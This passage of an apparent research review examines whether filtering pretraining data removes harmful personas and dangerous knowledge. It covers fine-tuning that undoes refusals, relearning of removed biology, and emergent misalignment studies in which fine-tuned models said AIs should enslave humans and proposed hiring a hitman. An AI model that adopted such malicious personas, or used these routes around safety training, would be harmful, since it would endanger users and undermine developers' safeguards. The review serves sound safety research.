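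Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, ran a follow-up with models of the same size and 600 billion training tokens. They introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or not at all. The last of these base models, trained only on safe text, was the most likely to complete harmful prompts. None of the models had yet had separate refusal training, so fragile refusals from that stage cannot explain this result. However, the other three models had trained on refusals during pretraining, and the study included no model trained on unfiltered text. It therefore supports adding lessons and refusals but does not show that filtering alone is worse than doing nothing.

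### Examples of compliance in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues gave models from the study by Maini and colleagues samples of harmful behaviour, which the mathematics problems had not contained. They compared an unfiltered model with a filtered one, both trained to follow instructions, and scored their answers to 250 harmful requests. The score depended on whether a model tried to comply and how well it succeeded.

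Fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of compliance worked almost as well on the filtered model as on the unfiltered one. Few-shot prompting worked substantially better on the filtered model. Both results are averages over versions of each model with various added defences. O'Brien and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to large models.

They describe the filtered model only as one whose training data "was filtered for toxic and harmful text", so it is unclear exactly which model they used. The description fits the model trained on documents that scored 0, but Maini and colleagues also released SafeLM, which combines filtering with rewritten documents, refusals and moral education. If the filtered model was SafeLM, the comparison measures the effect of all these changes together.

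With samples in the prompt, the filtered model complied more often than its unfiltered twin, which is odd if the samples helped it reconstruct the deleted persona. The samples might bring the filtered model up to its twin's level, but the twin had the same samples and was also trained on the deleted text, so it should play a harmful character at least as well. A leak in the filter could likewise only make the filtered model more like its twin. Some other difference must explain the result, most likely weaker refusals in the filtered model, since both models had been trained to refuse before the test and the samples worked against that training.

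The fine-tuning result is easier to reconcile with reconstruction. Training on thousands of examples probably leaves little difference in refusals, but the filtered model still has a slight disadvantage. This is roughly what we would expect if most harmful answers need only a willingness to comply and a few need something the filter removed.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested SafeLM again and found it similarly easy to retrain. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, both SafeLM and a comparison model that had ordinary pretraining followed by safety training complied with more than 75% of harmful requests. The comparison model was pretrained on educational web pages that were already fairly clean, so it is not a truly unfiltered baseline. Still, the result suggests that adding refusals and moral lessons to pretraining provides little protection against deliberate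 harmful fine-tuning.

### Recognising harm in order to refuse it

If filtering weakens refusals, it may be because a model must recognize harm before it can refuse to cause it. Li and colleagues' probes provide some support, since training on 4chan made the model slightly better at separating toxic from harmless text. They also cite Longpre and colleagues, who found that removing toxic text from pretraining made models worse at identifying toxicity.

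Rathi and Radford found a case where filtering had the opposite effect. They used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, removed it from pretraining, and then trained models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse health questions and answer others. For one model, the filter replaced individual medical words and phrases in the pretraining data with a blank marker. This model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. So a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it has barely seen.

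Rathi and Radford suggest that this works because medicine has its own vocabulary, so the model only has to detect words it was never trained to predict. Abusive text mostly uses words that also appear in harmless text, so a model cannot detect it this way. The filtered models also had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, which suggests that they could identify medicine as unfamiliar but had learned little about it.

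The con artist's letters are more like abuse than medicine in this respect. They consist of greetings, compliments and stories about delayed payments. A filtered model might learn to refuse any request that mentions fraud, even one from a victim who wants help, and still write a warm letter asking a widow to cover a customs fee.

The way a developer filters may also matter. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead of words and phrases, the resulting model learned to refuse ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Removing a con artist's letters also means removing whole documents. But when they used probes to tell medical words from other words, small filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. If the same holds for harm, large filtered models may learn what to refuse more easily.

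Even a small filtered model can probably recognise harm to some degree. Li and colleagues' clean model distinguished toxic text nearly as well as its twin, as measured by the average probe. A model that fails to recognise harm does not necessarily know how to do harm well. The claim that a model must know harm to refuse it explains why a filtered model might comply more often, but not where it gets the content of its answers.

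### What leaks can and cannot explain

Some of that content may come from harmful text that the filter missed. Stranisci and colleagues ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They then used guardrails, which are models that detect harmful content, to check the sentences that passed. One guardrail flagged 2,948 of these sentences for toxicity or for harmful portrayals of groups. This count probably overstates how much harmful text the filters missed, because human annotators would have kept most of what the guardrails flagged. But the count covers only about 257,000 sentences, a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus.

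One of the four filters was a list of sexual words previously used to build C4. Insults without those words could pass through it, so Li and colleagues' clean model was almost certainly trained on some abuse. If one token in ten thousand was abusive, the training data would have contained about 2 million abusive tokens, roughly as much text as fifteen novels. That might be enough for the model to learn the basic manner, particularly if the rarity of abuse in the data protects as little as the theory of prompting suggests.

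The filters also removed useful text. Two linguistics students who judged 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a sentence about the reaction to a Black woman who sang about sex in the early 1970s. A filtered corpus can therefore contain some abuse but lack many of the discussions that would help a model understand and recognise it.

Li, Tang and colleagues ruled out leaks by building an artificial world, MedSafetyWorld, and generating every sentence in it themselves. The sentences describe invented links between compounds and health outcomes. Forward sentences go from a compound to its effect, and backward sentences go from an outcome to a compound that causes it. Only backward sentences about harmful outcomes count as unsafe, because they tell someone how to hurt a person. Forward sentences about harmful outcomes are warnings about side effects.

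The researchers removed every unsafe statement from the training data and pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on the rest. The model had never seen an unsafe answer, but it gave one in 30.6% of cases under a prompt attack and in 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. It had apparently combined the warnings in its training data with its practice at answering backward questions about safe outcomes. When the researchers removed the warnings too, both rates fell almost to zero, but accuracy on safe questions also fell, from 73.5% to 53.9%.

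This matches what Abedsoltan and colleagues found with strings of digits, where a transformer could handle a missing combination but not a missing part. In the con artist's case, the warnings correspond to police reports and the safe backward questions to honest letters. But MedSafetyWorld only requires the model to reverse a single link, which is much simpler than writing a letter.

Rewriting the unsafe statements as warnings about dangerous behaviour worked worse than deleting them (43.0% versus 62.0%). This seems to contradict Maini and colleagues, whose rewritten documents made their model safer, but the tests measure different things. A rewritten statement in MedSafetyWorld still links the harmful outcome to the compound, and that link is enough for a model to give an unsafe answer. Results on the requests that Maini and colleagues used depend more on whether a model refuses. Rewriting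 a con artist's letters as lessons about fraud might likewise make a model more likely to refuse to write such letters, but also teach it more about how to write them.

### Compliance without a villain

The unsafe answers in MedSafetyWorld also do not require a persona. The model answers a question about causing heart failure just as it answers one about lowering blood pressure. Many harmful answers in the larger studies may have the same explanation. Instruction training teaches a model to do what users ask, so an ordinary helpful assistant can give harmful answers once its refusals fail. Few-shot examples of an assistant that always complies may strengthen this habit without making the model more malicious.

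This distinction hardly matters to a criminal who wants a single scam letter, because a helpful assistant that knows what such letters contain can write one on request. A longer fraud is harder to carry out this way, because the criminal cannot specify every reply in advance.

The 4chan experiment comes closer to testing a persona, because it measured the toxicity of what the models wrote when they hadn't been asked to be abusive. Leaving out the forum lowered toxicity by 8 points on one set of prompts and 15 on the other. But matching the tone of a hostile sentence is much easier than deceiving someone for weeks, so the experiment mainly suggests that deletion does little to prevent a model from copying a simple style from its prompt.

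## Models pretrained without dangerous knowledge

A model needs almost no information to copy a hostile tone, but some technical subjects consist largely of facts it cannot guess. The strongest evidence that the effects of deletion can last comes from experiments that removed text on such subjects. Researchers in these experiments removed a whole subject, including what harmless authors had written about it, whereas deleting a persona removes only the persona's own writing.

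### A subject removed from 550 billion tokens

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to filter out biology that could help someone cause mass harm. To measure how much of it a model had learned, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of exam questions on related but harmless material. The first 500 billion tokens were web pages. The last 50 billion included many scientific papers and worked questions, partly so that the unfiltered model would do reasonably well on the exam.

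The stricter of the two main filters used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on the subject. It discarded every document containing at least two of them, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the first stage and 9.4% in the second. On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the second stage, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%. This version was still cautious. Another run removed only the documents that the classifier rated as more likely relevant than not, which came to just 0.9% of the first stage. Most of what the strict filter removed was therefore probably ordinary biology and medicine. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once to match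 the number of tokens used for the unfiltered comparison model.

Scores on WMDP-Bio can mislead, because a model can answer many of the questions without knowing biology. Guessing gives 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. O'Brien and colleagues gave three other models the answer choices without the questions, and dropped the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three got right. They also ran a fill-in version that never presented the four choices together. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice.

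| Model | Multiple choice | Fill-in | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the fill-in questions, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On multiple choice they scored nine or ten points above guessing, possibly because some shortcuts remained in the questions. A filtered model might also score badly because it has had less practice with exam questions, so the researchers trained one filtered and one unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them remained. Filtering hardly changed general ability. The model with the milder filter had a higher average, but this comes mostly from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, and may be due to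 chance.

The unfiltered model also had limited dangerous knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size but was trained on far more text, scored 65% on the same multiple-choice questions. Filtering could therefore make only a limited difference, and the difference might be larger between a better-trained pair of models.

The filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one when O'Brien and colleagues put 16 other questions and their answers before each question. For compliance with harmful requests, however, the same researchers found that examples worked better on the filtered model than on the unfiltered one. This makes sense if examples mainly show a model how to respond and don't supply the facts it lacks.

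### How much text brings the subject back

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on papers about the missing subject, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. This did not fully restore the knowledge. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

They also fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, for the same number of steps. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject did not change. The knowledge quickly came back in models that had learned the subject and then undergone circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics. Training on unrelated text can undo suppression, as when mathematics problems weakened refusals in the experiment by Maini and colleagues, but it can't teach a model facts that the text doesn't contain.

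Maiwald and colleagues interpret the main result less favourably, as showing that fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens is enough to recover the lost performance. They estimate that one such run costs about 50 dollars if the attacker already has the text. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, but they expect getting the text to be harder than running the fine-tuning, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. Text for restoring the con artist would be easier to get, because scam letters are common in ordinary email.

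By another measure, relearning seems to take thousands of times less training. Like Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge in *DETER*. They removed the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web pages. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, less text than a typical novel, their largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, matched its unfiltered counterpart.

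Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies measured recovery. O'Brien and colleagues asked exam questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the words of medical papers. Many of those words depend on how scientists write, and only some on medical facts. The unfiltered twin had trained on web pages, so a filtered model that had just trained on a few papers may have predicted their format better, which would hide some of its missing knowledge. The twin was also easier to match because it had trained on only about 20 billion tokens. With Glarou and Jaggi's measure, the con artist persona might appear to have recovered as soon as the model had learned his greetings and his habit of apologising for the delay.

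Glarou and Jaggi also made relearning harder by adding, after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, one step that made the removed medical text less probable. Their largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up. That was 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but only 0.01% of the amount of text in its pretraining. A model trained this way has been exposed to the removed text, even if only to learn to predict it badly, so this result isn't evidence about models that have never encountered a persona.

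### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical snippets behind. In the web pages that Rathi and Radford used, a document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the words in those documents were medical. At the same time, 77% of all documents contained at least one medical word. Rathi and Radford instead trained a classifier to judge each token in context, so that it could tell a virus in a patient from one in a computer.

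They then tried two ways of removing the marked tokens. With masking, the model reads the medical words as context but is not trained to predict them. Full removal also replaces the words with a blank marker, so the model never reads them.

Replacing medical text with blanks had a much larger effect than discarding documents. At the largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as the model trained with blanks. It needed about one thirtieth to match the model trained without the discarded documents. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to guessing.

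Despite the blanks, the model still wrote in the style of health advice. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it explained that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C, apparently using the other meaning of "cold". A grader who knew no medicine would notice this mistake but miss many others. A model with a deleted persona might likewise write confidently and in a suitable tone but get the substance wrong.

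Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster at medicine as they grew. Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones. Both groups improved equally on other proteins. A filter that seems weak in a small experiment may therefore have more effect on a large model.

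The 1.8-billion-parameter models needed about nine times as many tokens to relearn the removed knowledge after full removal as after document filtering, and about four times as many as after masking. (Glarou and Jaggi found only a twofold advantage over document filtering in their billion-parameter model.) The difference between removal and masking suggests that a model learns something useful from words it reads but never has to predict. If a developer kept the police reports that quote a con artist but trained the model only on the detective's words, the model would still use the quoted letter to predict the detective's comments on it. Blanking out the quotation would probably teach the model less about the con artist, but it would also make the report harder to follow.

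It is less clear how model size affects the amount of fine-tuning needed to relearn the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less as a share of their pretraining computation, while Maiwald and colleagues found that, for predicting protein sequences, larger models needed more as a share of their pretraining tokens. These results may conflict less than they appear to. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so the same amount of fine-tuning was a smaller share of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, and their larger models learned faster from each fine-tuning step but had a larger gap to close.

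Rathi and Radford warn that the benefits of filtering could shrink again in very capable models, which might learn a subject from the few samples that slip past the filter, or from examples that a search tool puts in the prompt. They also deliberately mislabelled some tokens and found that even a small rise in the error rate made the filter considerably less effective. Labels for a con artist's friendly messages would surely contain more errors than labels for medicine. More aggressive filtering can compensate for a poor classifier if the model is large enough, but in the con artist's case it would also remove many genuine love letters.

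### When the prompt contains the answer

Fine-tuning is unnecessary if a user can paste in the missing facts. To test whether this works, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 papers on the dangerous subject and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but easy with it. A model saw only the question in the closed-book version and also saw the abstract in the open-book version.

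When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, about as well as their unfiltered counterpart. They could still understand text about a subject left out of their pretraining. Circuit breaking prevented models, including filtered ones, from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model on the subject and gave it the abstract.

The test was easy by design, since each abstract contained the answer to its question. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could often read it without a model's help. A harder test would use questions that require combining the passage with other knowledge from the same field. Only the unfiltered model would have any of that knowledge, so the two models' scores might differ again.

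Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that a prompt can restore more than the facts it states. They imagine a model that classifies animals by six properties. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger. The model can still recognise cats, and it still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. A user who describes a tiger as a big, striped cat therefore gives the model everything it needs to reason about tigers. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the properties too, and the model could no longer recognise zebras.

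In their notation, M is the original model, M̂ is the model without the knowledge, and X̂ is the set of questions that depend on it. The removed knowledge has returned if

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

In words, the model without the knowledge, when given a suitable prompt, answers roughly as the original model would without that prompt. No removal method can do better than never training on the knowledge, and Shumailov and colleagues argue that even a model never trained on it remains vulnerable. Their argument therefore applies to filtering the training data as well as to removing knowledge after training.

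They support the argument with examples rather than experiments, and the tiger is a favourable example because a few words define it completely. They acknowledge that models cannot perfectly solve some tasks from a description alone. A model that has never read about medicine would need a definition of "cold", definitions of many of the words in that definition, and some idea of how they fit together. The argument works best for something that combines a few familiar parts, such as the earlier example of a con artist with three traits.

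*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing information from a model from suppressing it in the model's outputs. Filtering the training data does the first, but a developer who wants to prevent the model from writing scam letters needs the second. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to screen prompts and answers. Developers can do this when users reach the model through their service, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the screening out.

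### Facts, manner and skill

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for knowledge than for propensities because knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. This would explain why the effects of filtering lasted in their experiments, but filtering did little for models trained without toxic text. Rathi and Radford, by contrast, expect their results to extend to filtering that shapes a model's character, such as removing stories about misaligned AI, though they did not test this.

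Neither view is much help with a persona that combines a propensity with facts or skill. In that case, it is useful to ask what a model can still learn from the remaining text and what a prompt could add.

The con artist loses little, because other people's letters and the police reports still cover most of his role. O'Brien and colleagues found that missing facts stay missing, but their filter removed everything on the subject, whoever wrote it. To get the same lasting effect, a developer would have to remove fraud as a subject, and the resulting model could not warn a victim. Even then, a user could supply the facts by pasting in a news report about the scheme.

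Another possible persona is an expert saboteur, an engineer who wants a factory to fail without anyone noticing. Few saboteurs publish their work, so deleting their writing would change almost nothing. The persona is dangerous because of its knowledge of machinery, which comes from manuals and textbooks by honest engineers. If that text remains, the model may be able to combine the knowledge with a hostile motive, much as the models in MedSafetyWorld turned warnings about side effects into harmful answers. If the developer removes the text, the model could still play someone who hates the factory, but would probably be as wrong about the machines as Rathi and Radford's model was about colds.

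Deletion would therefore protect best against the saboteur, but only if the developer deletes the engineering knowledge, which the factory's own maintenance crew may need. A manual in the prompt would restore what the manual contains, but an expert knows the contents of many manuals and which one matters. The open-book test always supplied the right passage, so it did not measure whether the model could choose it.

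The skilled manipulator fits the hypothesis least well. Someone who spends months making a colleague doubt her own judgment needs few facts, and his concerned tone is easy to copy. The hard part is working out what she fears, when to press her and when to apologise. This takes precision, because a badly timed remark can ruin the plan, but the skill does not come from a small part of the training data. Negotiators, therapists, parents and novelists all practise parts of it, mostly for benign purposes. Rathi and Radford note that a filter trained to recognise related knowledge may miss text that strongly influences a capability. Manipulation seems especially prone to this problem because it has no vocabulary of its own.

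Filtering would therefore probably weaken a model's skill at manipulation less than its knowledge of a technical subject. It might still weaken that skill more than the ability to be rude, because the deleted conversations could be the main examples of one person using all these moves on another over a long period, and the small transformers failed when a familiar element had to fill a new role.

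If deletion does remove part of the skill, a prompt may not easily restore it. A handbook on manipulation can state rules, but models made better use of a grammar book's examples than of its explanations. A few examples may not be enough either, judging by the 1930 model's attempts at Python. In contrast, a single passage pasted into the prompt can restore facts like those O'Brien and colleagues removed, even though a filter can otherwise keep them out for a long time.

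No one seems to have tested this prediction on a social skill. Medical exams come closest, because some of their questions describe a patient and ask for a judgment, but a model without the medical facts would get those wrong whether or not it could reason like a doctor. A better test would delete every transcript of a negotiation from the pretraining data, keep the textbooks on negotiating, and have the filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model bargain with the same people. If the filtered model could explain the right strategy but consistently got worse deals, deletion would have removed a skill without removing the knowledge behind it. Researchers could then add transcripts to its prompt, a few at a time, and count how many it needed to do as well as the unfiltered model.

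## Fine-tuning that brings out personas already learned

Fine-tuning had to supply the facts to restore missing knowledge. It can also change a model's whole character, sometimes with examples that contain almost none of the new character's writing. A common explanation is that the model already learned the character during pretraining and fine-tuning only makes it more prominent. If so, deleting the character from the pretraining data might leave fine-tuning with nothing to bring out.

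### Insecure code and unrelated malice

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Every answer was code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model rate the answers. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers, but the fine-tuned model gave them 20% of the time. It said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. This effect is called emergent misalignment. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of malicious answers was about 50%.

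These rates depend heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers picked the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions those researchers had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on three comparison datasets. One contained secure code, and another contained the same insecure code, but with the user asking for the flaws, for example to teach a security class. The third trained the model to comply with harmful requests. None produced similar misalignment. The model trained to comply did what harmful users asked but did not express malice unprompted, while the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Emergent misalignment therefore differs from the failed refusals that probably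 explain many results on models pretrained without toxic text.

The educational dataset is the most informative comparison, because the code is the same and only the apparent motive differs. A helpful teacher might write flawed code on request, but someone who slips it into a stranger's program without saying so is more likely to be careless or malicious. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the answers. Marks and colleagues similarly advise asking what sort of character would give the answers in a dataset.

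Betley and colleagues then tried examples with even less content. They told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. The results often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They removed the instruction and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 of these examples. That copy also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the researchers formatted their questions like the training data.

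All of these models had already been trained as assistants, so the effect might have come from that training. Betley and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the insecure code. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a small web application and looked for malice in the text the program would display. It gave malicious answers more often than the assistant version did in the same test, while base models fine-tuned on secure code rarely did. The exact rates are doubtful because an answer can be both bad code and a malicious message, such as a script that opens a pop-up inviting the reader to join a cult. But the result makes it unlikely that emergent misalignment depends on assistant training.

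### Where the malice comes from

Six thousand flawed programs contain no information about dictators or hitmen, so the model must have learned to write answers about them before fine-tuning. The same reasoning applies to a one-sentence prompt that produces pages of detailed scam letters.

An experiment with even less information in the training signal supports this. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. When they rewarded bad advice or insecure code, the models still became broadly misaligned. They suggest that misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model already represents it. After this training, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering sometimes described themselves in that reasoning as a "bad boy" or another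 character that was not ChatGPT.

The change to the network can also be tiny. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained an addition to a single layer of a 48-layer model and left all the other weights alone. If x is the layer's input, the addition changes its output by

b × (a · x)

where a and b are vectors learned in fine-tuning. The change therefore always lies along one direction, b, and only its strength varies with the input. This was enough to produce misaligned answers 9.5% to 21.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. It is hard to see how one direction could hold a new character's opinions on marriage, money and government, but it could easily make an existing character more prominent.

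Harmless characters can appear in the same way. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds. The model began to act as if it lived in that century, with manners the bird names could not have taught it.

These results show that the content came from the weights, but not that the model had already learned a complete villain persona. Fine-tuning might instead have led it to combine resentment, cruelty and contempt for rules, which it had learned from different authors. The difference matters for deletion because a model could still have these separate traits after a developer removed every author who combined them.

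### The toxic persona feature

To search for the character inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the important features to form during pretraining, and they obtained 2.1 million features.

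They then gave the same 44 prompts to GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. For each feature i, they calculated

change(i) = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

and kept the 1,000 features that had increased the most. A feature can increase without affecting behaviour, so they steered the original model with each candidate and checked whether it began to give malicious answers. This left ten features with strong effects, which also reduced malice when the researchers subtracted them from the fine-tuned models. Finally, they looked at which texts activated the ten features most strongly.

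The feature with the strongest effect responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives examples, including a passage in which German servicemen in the Second World War joke about firing on a crowd and another in which a Harry Potter fan fiction character plots to trick Harry into marriage. When Wang and colleagues raised this feature in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. Lowering it almost eliminated malice in a model fine-tuned on insecure code, but had less effect on one fine-tuned on bad legal advice.

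The feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined. It was also noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the model still gave no malicious answers. A persona can therefore become more active inside a model before ordinary tests detect it.

Many of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice or mocking reviews. Different fine-tuning datasets increased the activity of different combinations of features and led to different kinds of misbehaviour. For example, models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers and showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction. No single feature reproduced any model's full pattern of misbehaviour. Fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen a mixture of characters or tones, and the toxic persona is an important part of that mixture.

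The passages suggest that a developer would have to delete many kinds of text to remove this feature. Deleting only documents written by malicious people would leave newspaper articles that quote war criminals and novels with murderers' speeches.

Wang and colleagues' method is also biased toward the explanation that fine-tuning strengthens something the model has already learned. Their sparse autoencoder was trained on pretraining text and describes every change using features found in that text, so it could miss a feature that fine-tuning had created. The steering results are stronger evidence, since strengthening the toxic persona feature changed the original GPT-4o's behaviour without any harmful fine-tuning. But GPT-4o's ordinary training data contained many villains, so the experiment does not show what fine-tuning would do if the feature were absent.

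### Removing a persona subspace during fine-tuning

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, came closer to testing this by preventing a model from using part of its activations while it learned. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open assistant model that had not undergone harmful fine-tuning, the same answers under two descriptions of the same speaker, one dangerously reckless and the other careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker.

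Nadaf repeated this in four domains, including medicine and code, and summarised the differences in each domain as four directions. These four directions span a small subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces of the same size. The model therefore represented a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in similar ways.

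To remove a subspace from an activation vector h, one subtracts the part of h that lies inside it:

h′ = h − U Uᵀ h

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Nadaf applied this at every step of fine-tuning on harmful advice, and separately added the persona subspace to the original model with increasing strength.

| Experiment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning, nothing removed | 27.7% |
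| Harmful fine-tuning, persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, random subspace removed throughout | 27.5% |
| Original model, persona subspace added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |
| Original model, random direction added at the same strength | 0% |

Removing a random subspace of the same size does not stop a model from becoming misaligned, and pushing its activations equally far in a random direction does not make it malicious, so the size of the intervention alone does not explain either result. The persona subspace could still matter because the model uses it heavily for many purposes. A random subspace probably carries much less of the model's activity, and Nadaf did not test another subspace that carried as much as the persona subspace. Nadaf did check one heavily used direction, the one associated with the assistant character. Removing only the part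 of the persona subspace unrelated to that direction still prevented all misaligned answers.

Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data. Its score for giving such advice fell from 0.902 to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. The intervention may therefore have prevented the model from playing any bad character, even within the one subject it was supposed to learn. That would still interest a developer who wants to delete a persona, but it would make the result weaker evidence that the subspace specifically carries misbehaviour from one subject to another.

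Timing also mattered. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by about a third. Editing the weights after fine-tuning also failed. In one case, Nadaf could bring the behaviour back with as small a push as before the edit, and about 97% of the persona structure had re-formed in the part of the weights that the edit had cleared. Removing a persona after a model has learned it therefore seems much harder than preventing the model from using it during learning.

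"Pre-existing" in the title means that the subspace existed before the harmful fine-tuning, not that it came from malicious authors' own writing. Nadaf studied an assistant model and leaves open whether the subspace formed in pretraining or later. A model might also learn the contrast between reckless and careful speakers from accident reports and novels. Since a description of the speaker was enough to reveal the subspace, a model may be able to learn this sort of structure from descriptions.

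### Villain stories and question-and-answer pairs

If a model learned its persona features from villain stories, fine-tuning it on more such stories might activate those features more strongly and cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues tested this with the web documents that had most strongly activated the features, such as stories of villains and domination.

The features probably affect behaviour. Raising a single feature made Gemma 3 27B give harmful answers 62% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for the four models after fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice. When Vetter and colleagues steered with randomly chosen features that had also increased during fine-tuning, the average rate was at most 0.2%.

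To test the documents, the researchers selected 1,000 for each of three features, had a language model write a matching question for each document, and removed web clutter while preserving the human author's content and tone. Fine-tuning on these pairs did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on the raw documents was even less effective, although it raised the intended feature in 21 of 23 tests. Evidently, raising a feature a little is not always enough to change how a model answers.

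They then had GPT-4o-mini use each document as inspiration for a new question and answer. These synthetic pairs produced misalignment rates of up to about 10%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs based on documents for one model's feature also produced misalignment in another model. Synthetic pairs based on random documents produced less misalignment (for Gemma 3, 4.0% compared with 10.4%), so the villainous content mattered as well as the format.

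Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant instead of teaching a new one. On this view, training on a villain story gives the model another example of a character it could already write, while training on villainous answers to users' questions teaches it that the assistant is the villain. This distinction resembles the one between mentioning words and using them. It is also similar to the earlier finding that the same bad advice had little effect on a model when it appeared as documents to consult.

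Minder and colleagues try to use the same process for a beneficial purpose. They add short first-person moral reflections to pretraining documents, all written in the voice of one well-defined persona and preceded by a marker that later introduces the assistant's answers. Later training only has to attach the assistant to this persona, a step they call "persona binding". If attaching the assistant to a persona the model has already learned is easier than building a new one, deleting a harmful persona from the training data would remove the easier route, but someone fine-tuning the model could still try to build that persona.

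Human writing can cause broad misalignment, which is evidence against the idea that text written by a language model has some property that makes it especially effective. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions posted online, using either the most popular or the least popular answer to each question. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, and the unpopular answers caused more. This human writing already consisted of questions and answers, which suggests that format was a large part of the problem with the villain stories.

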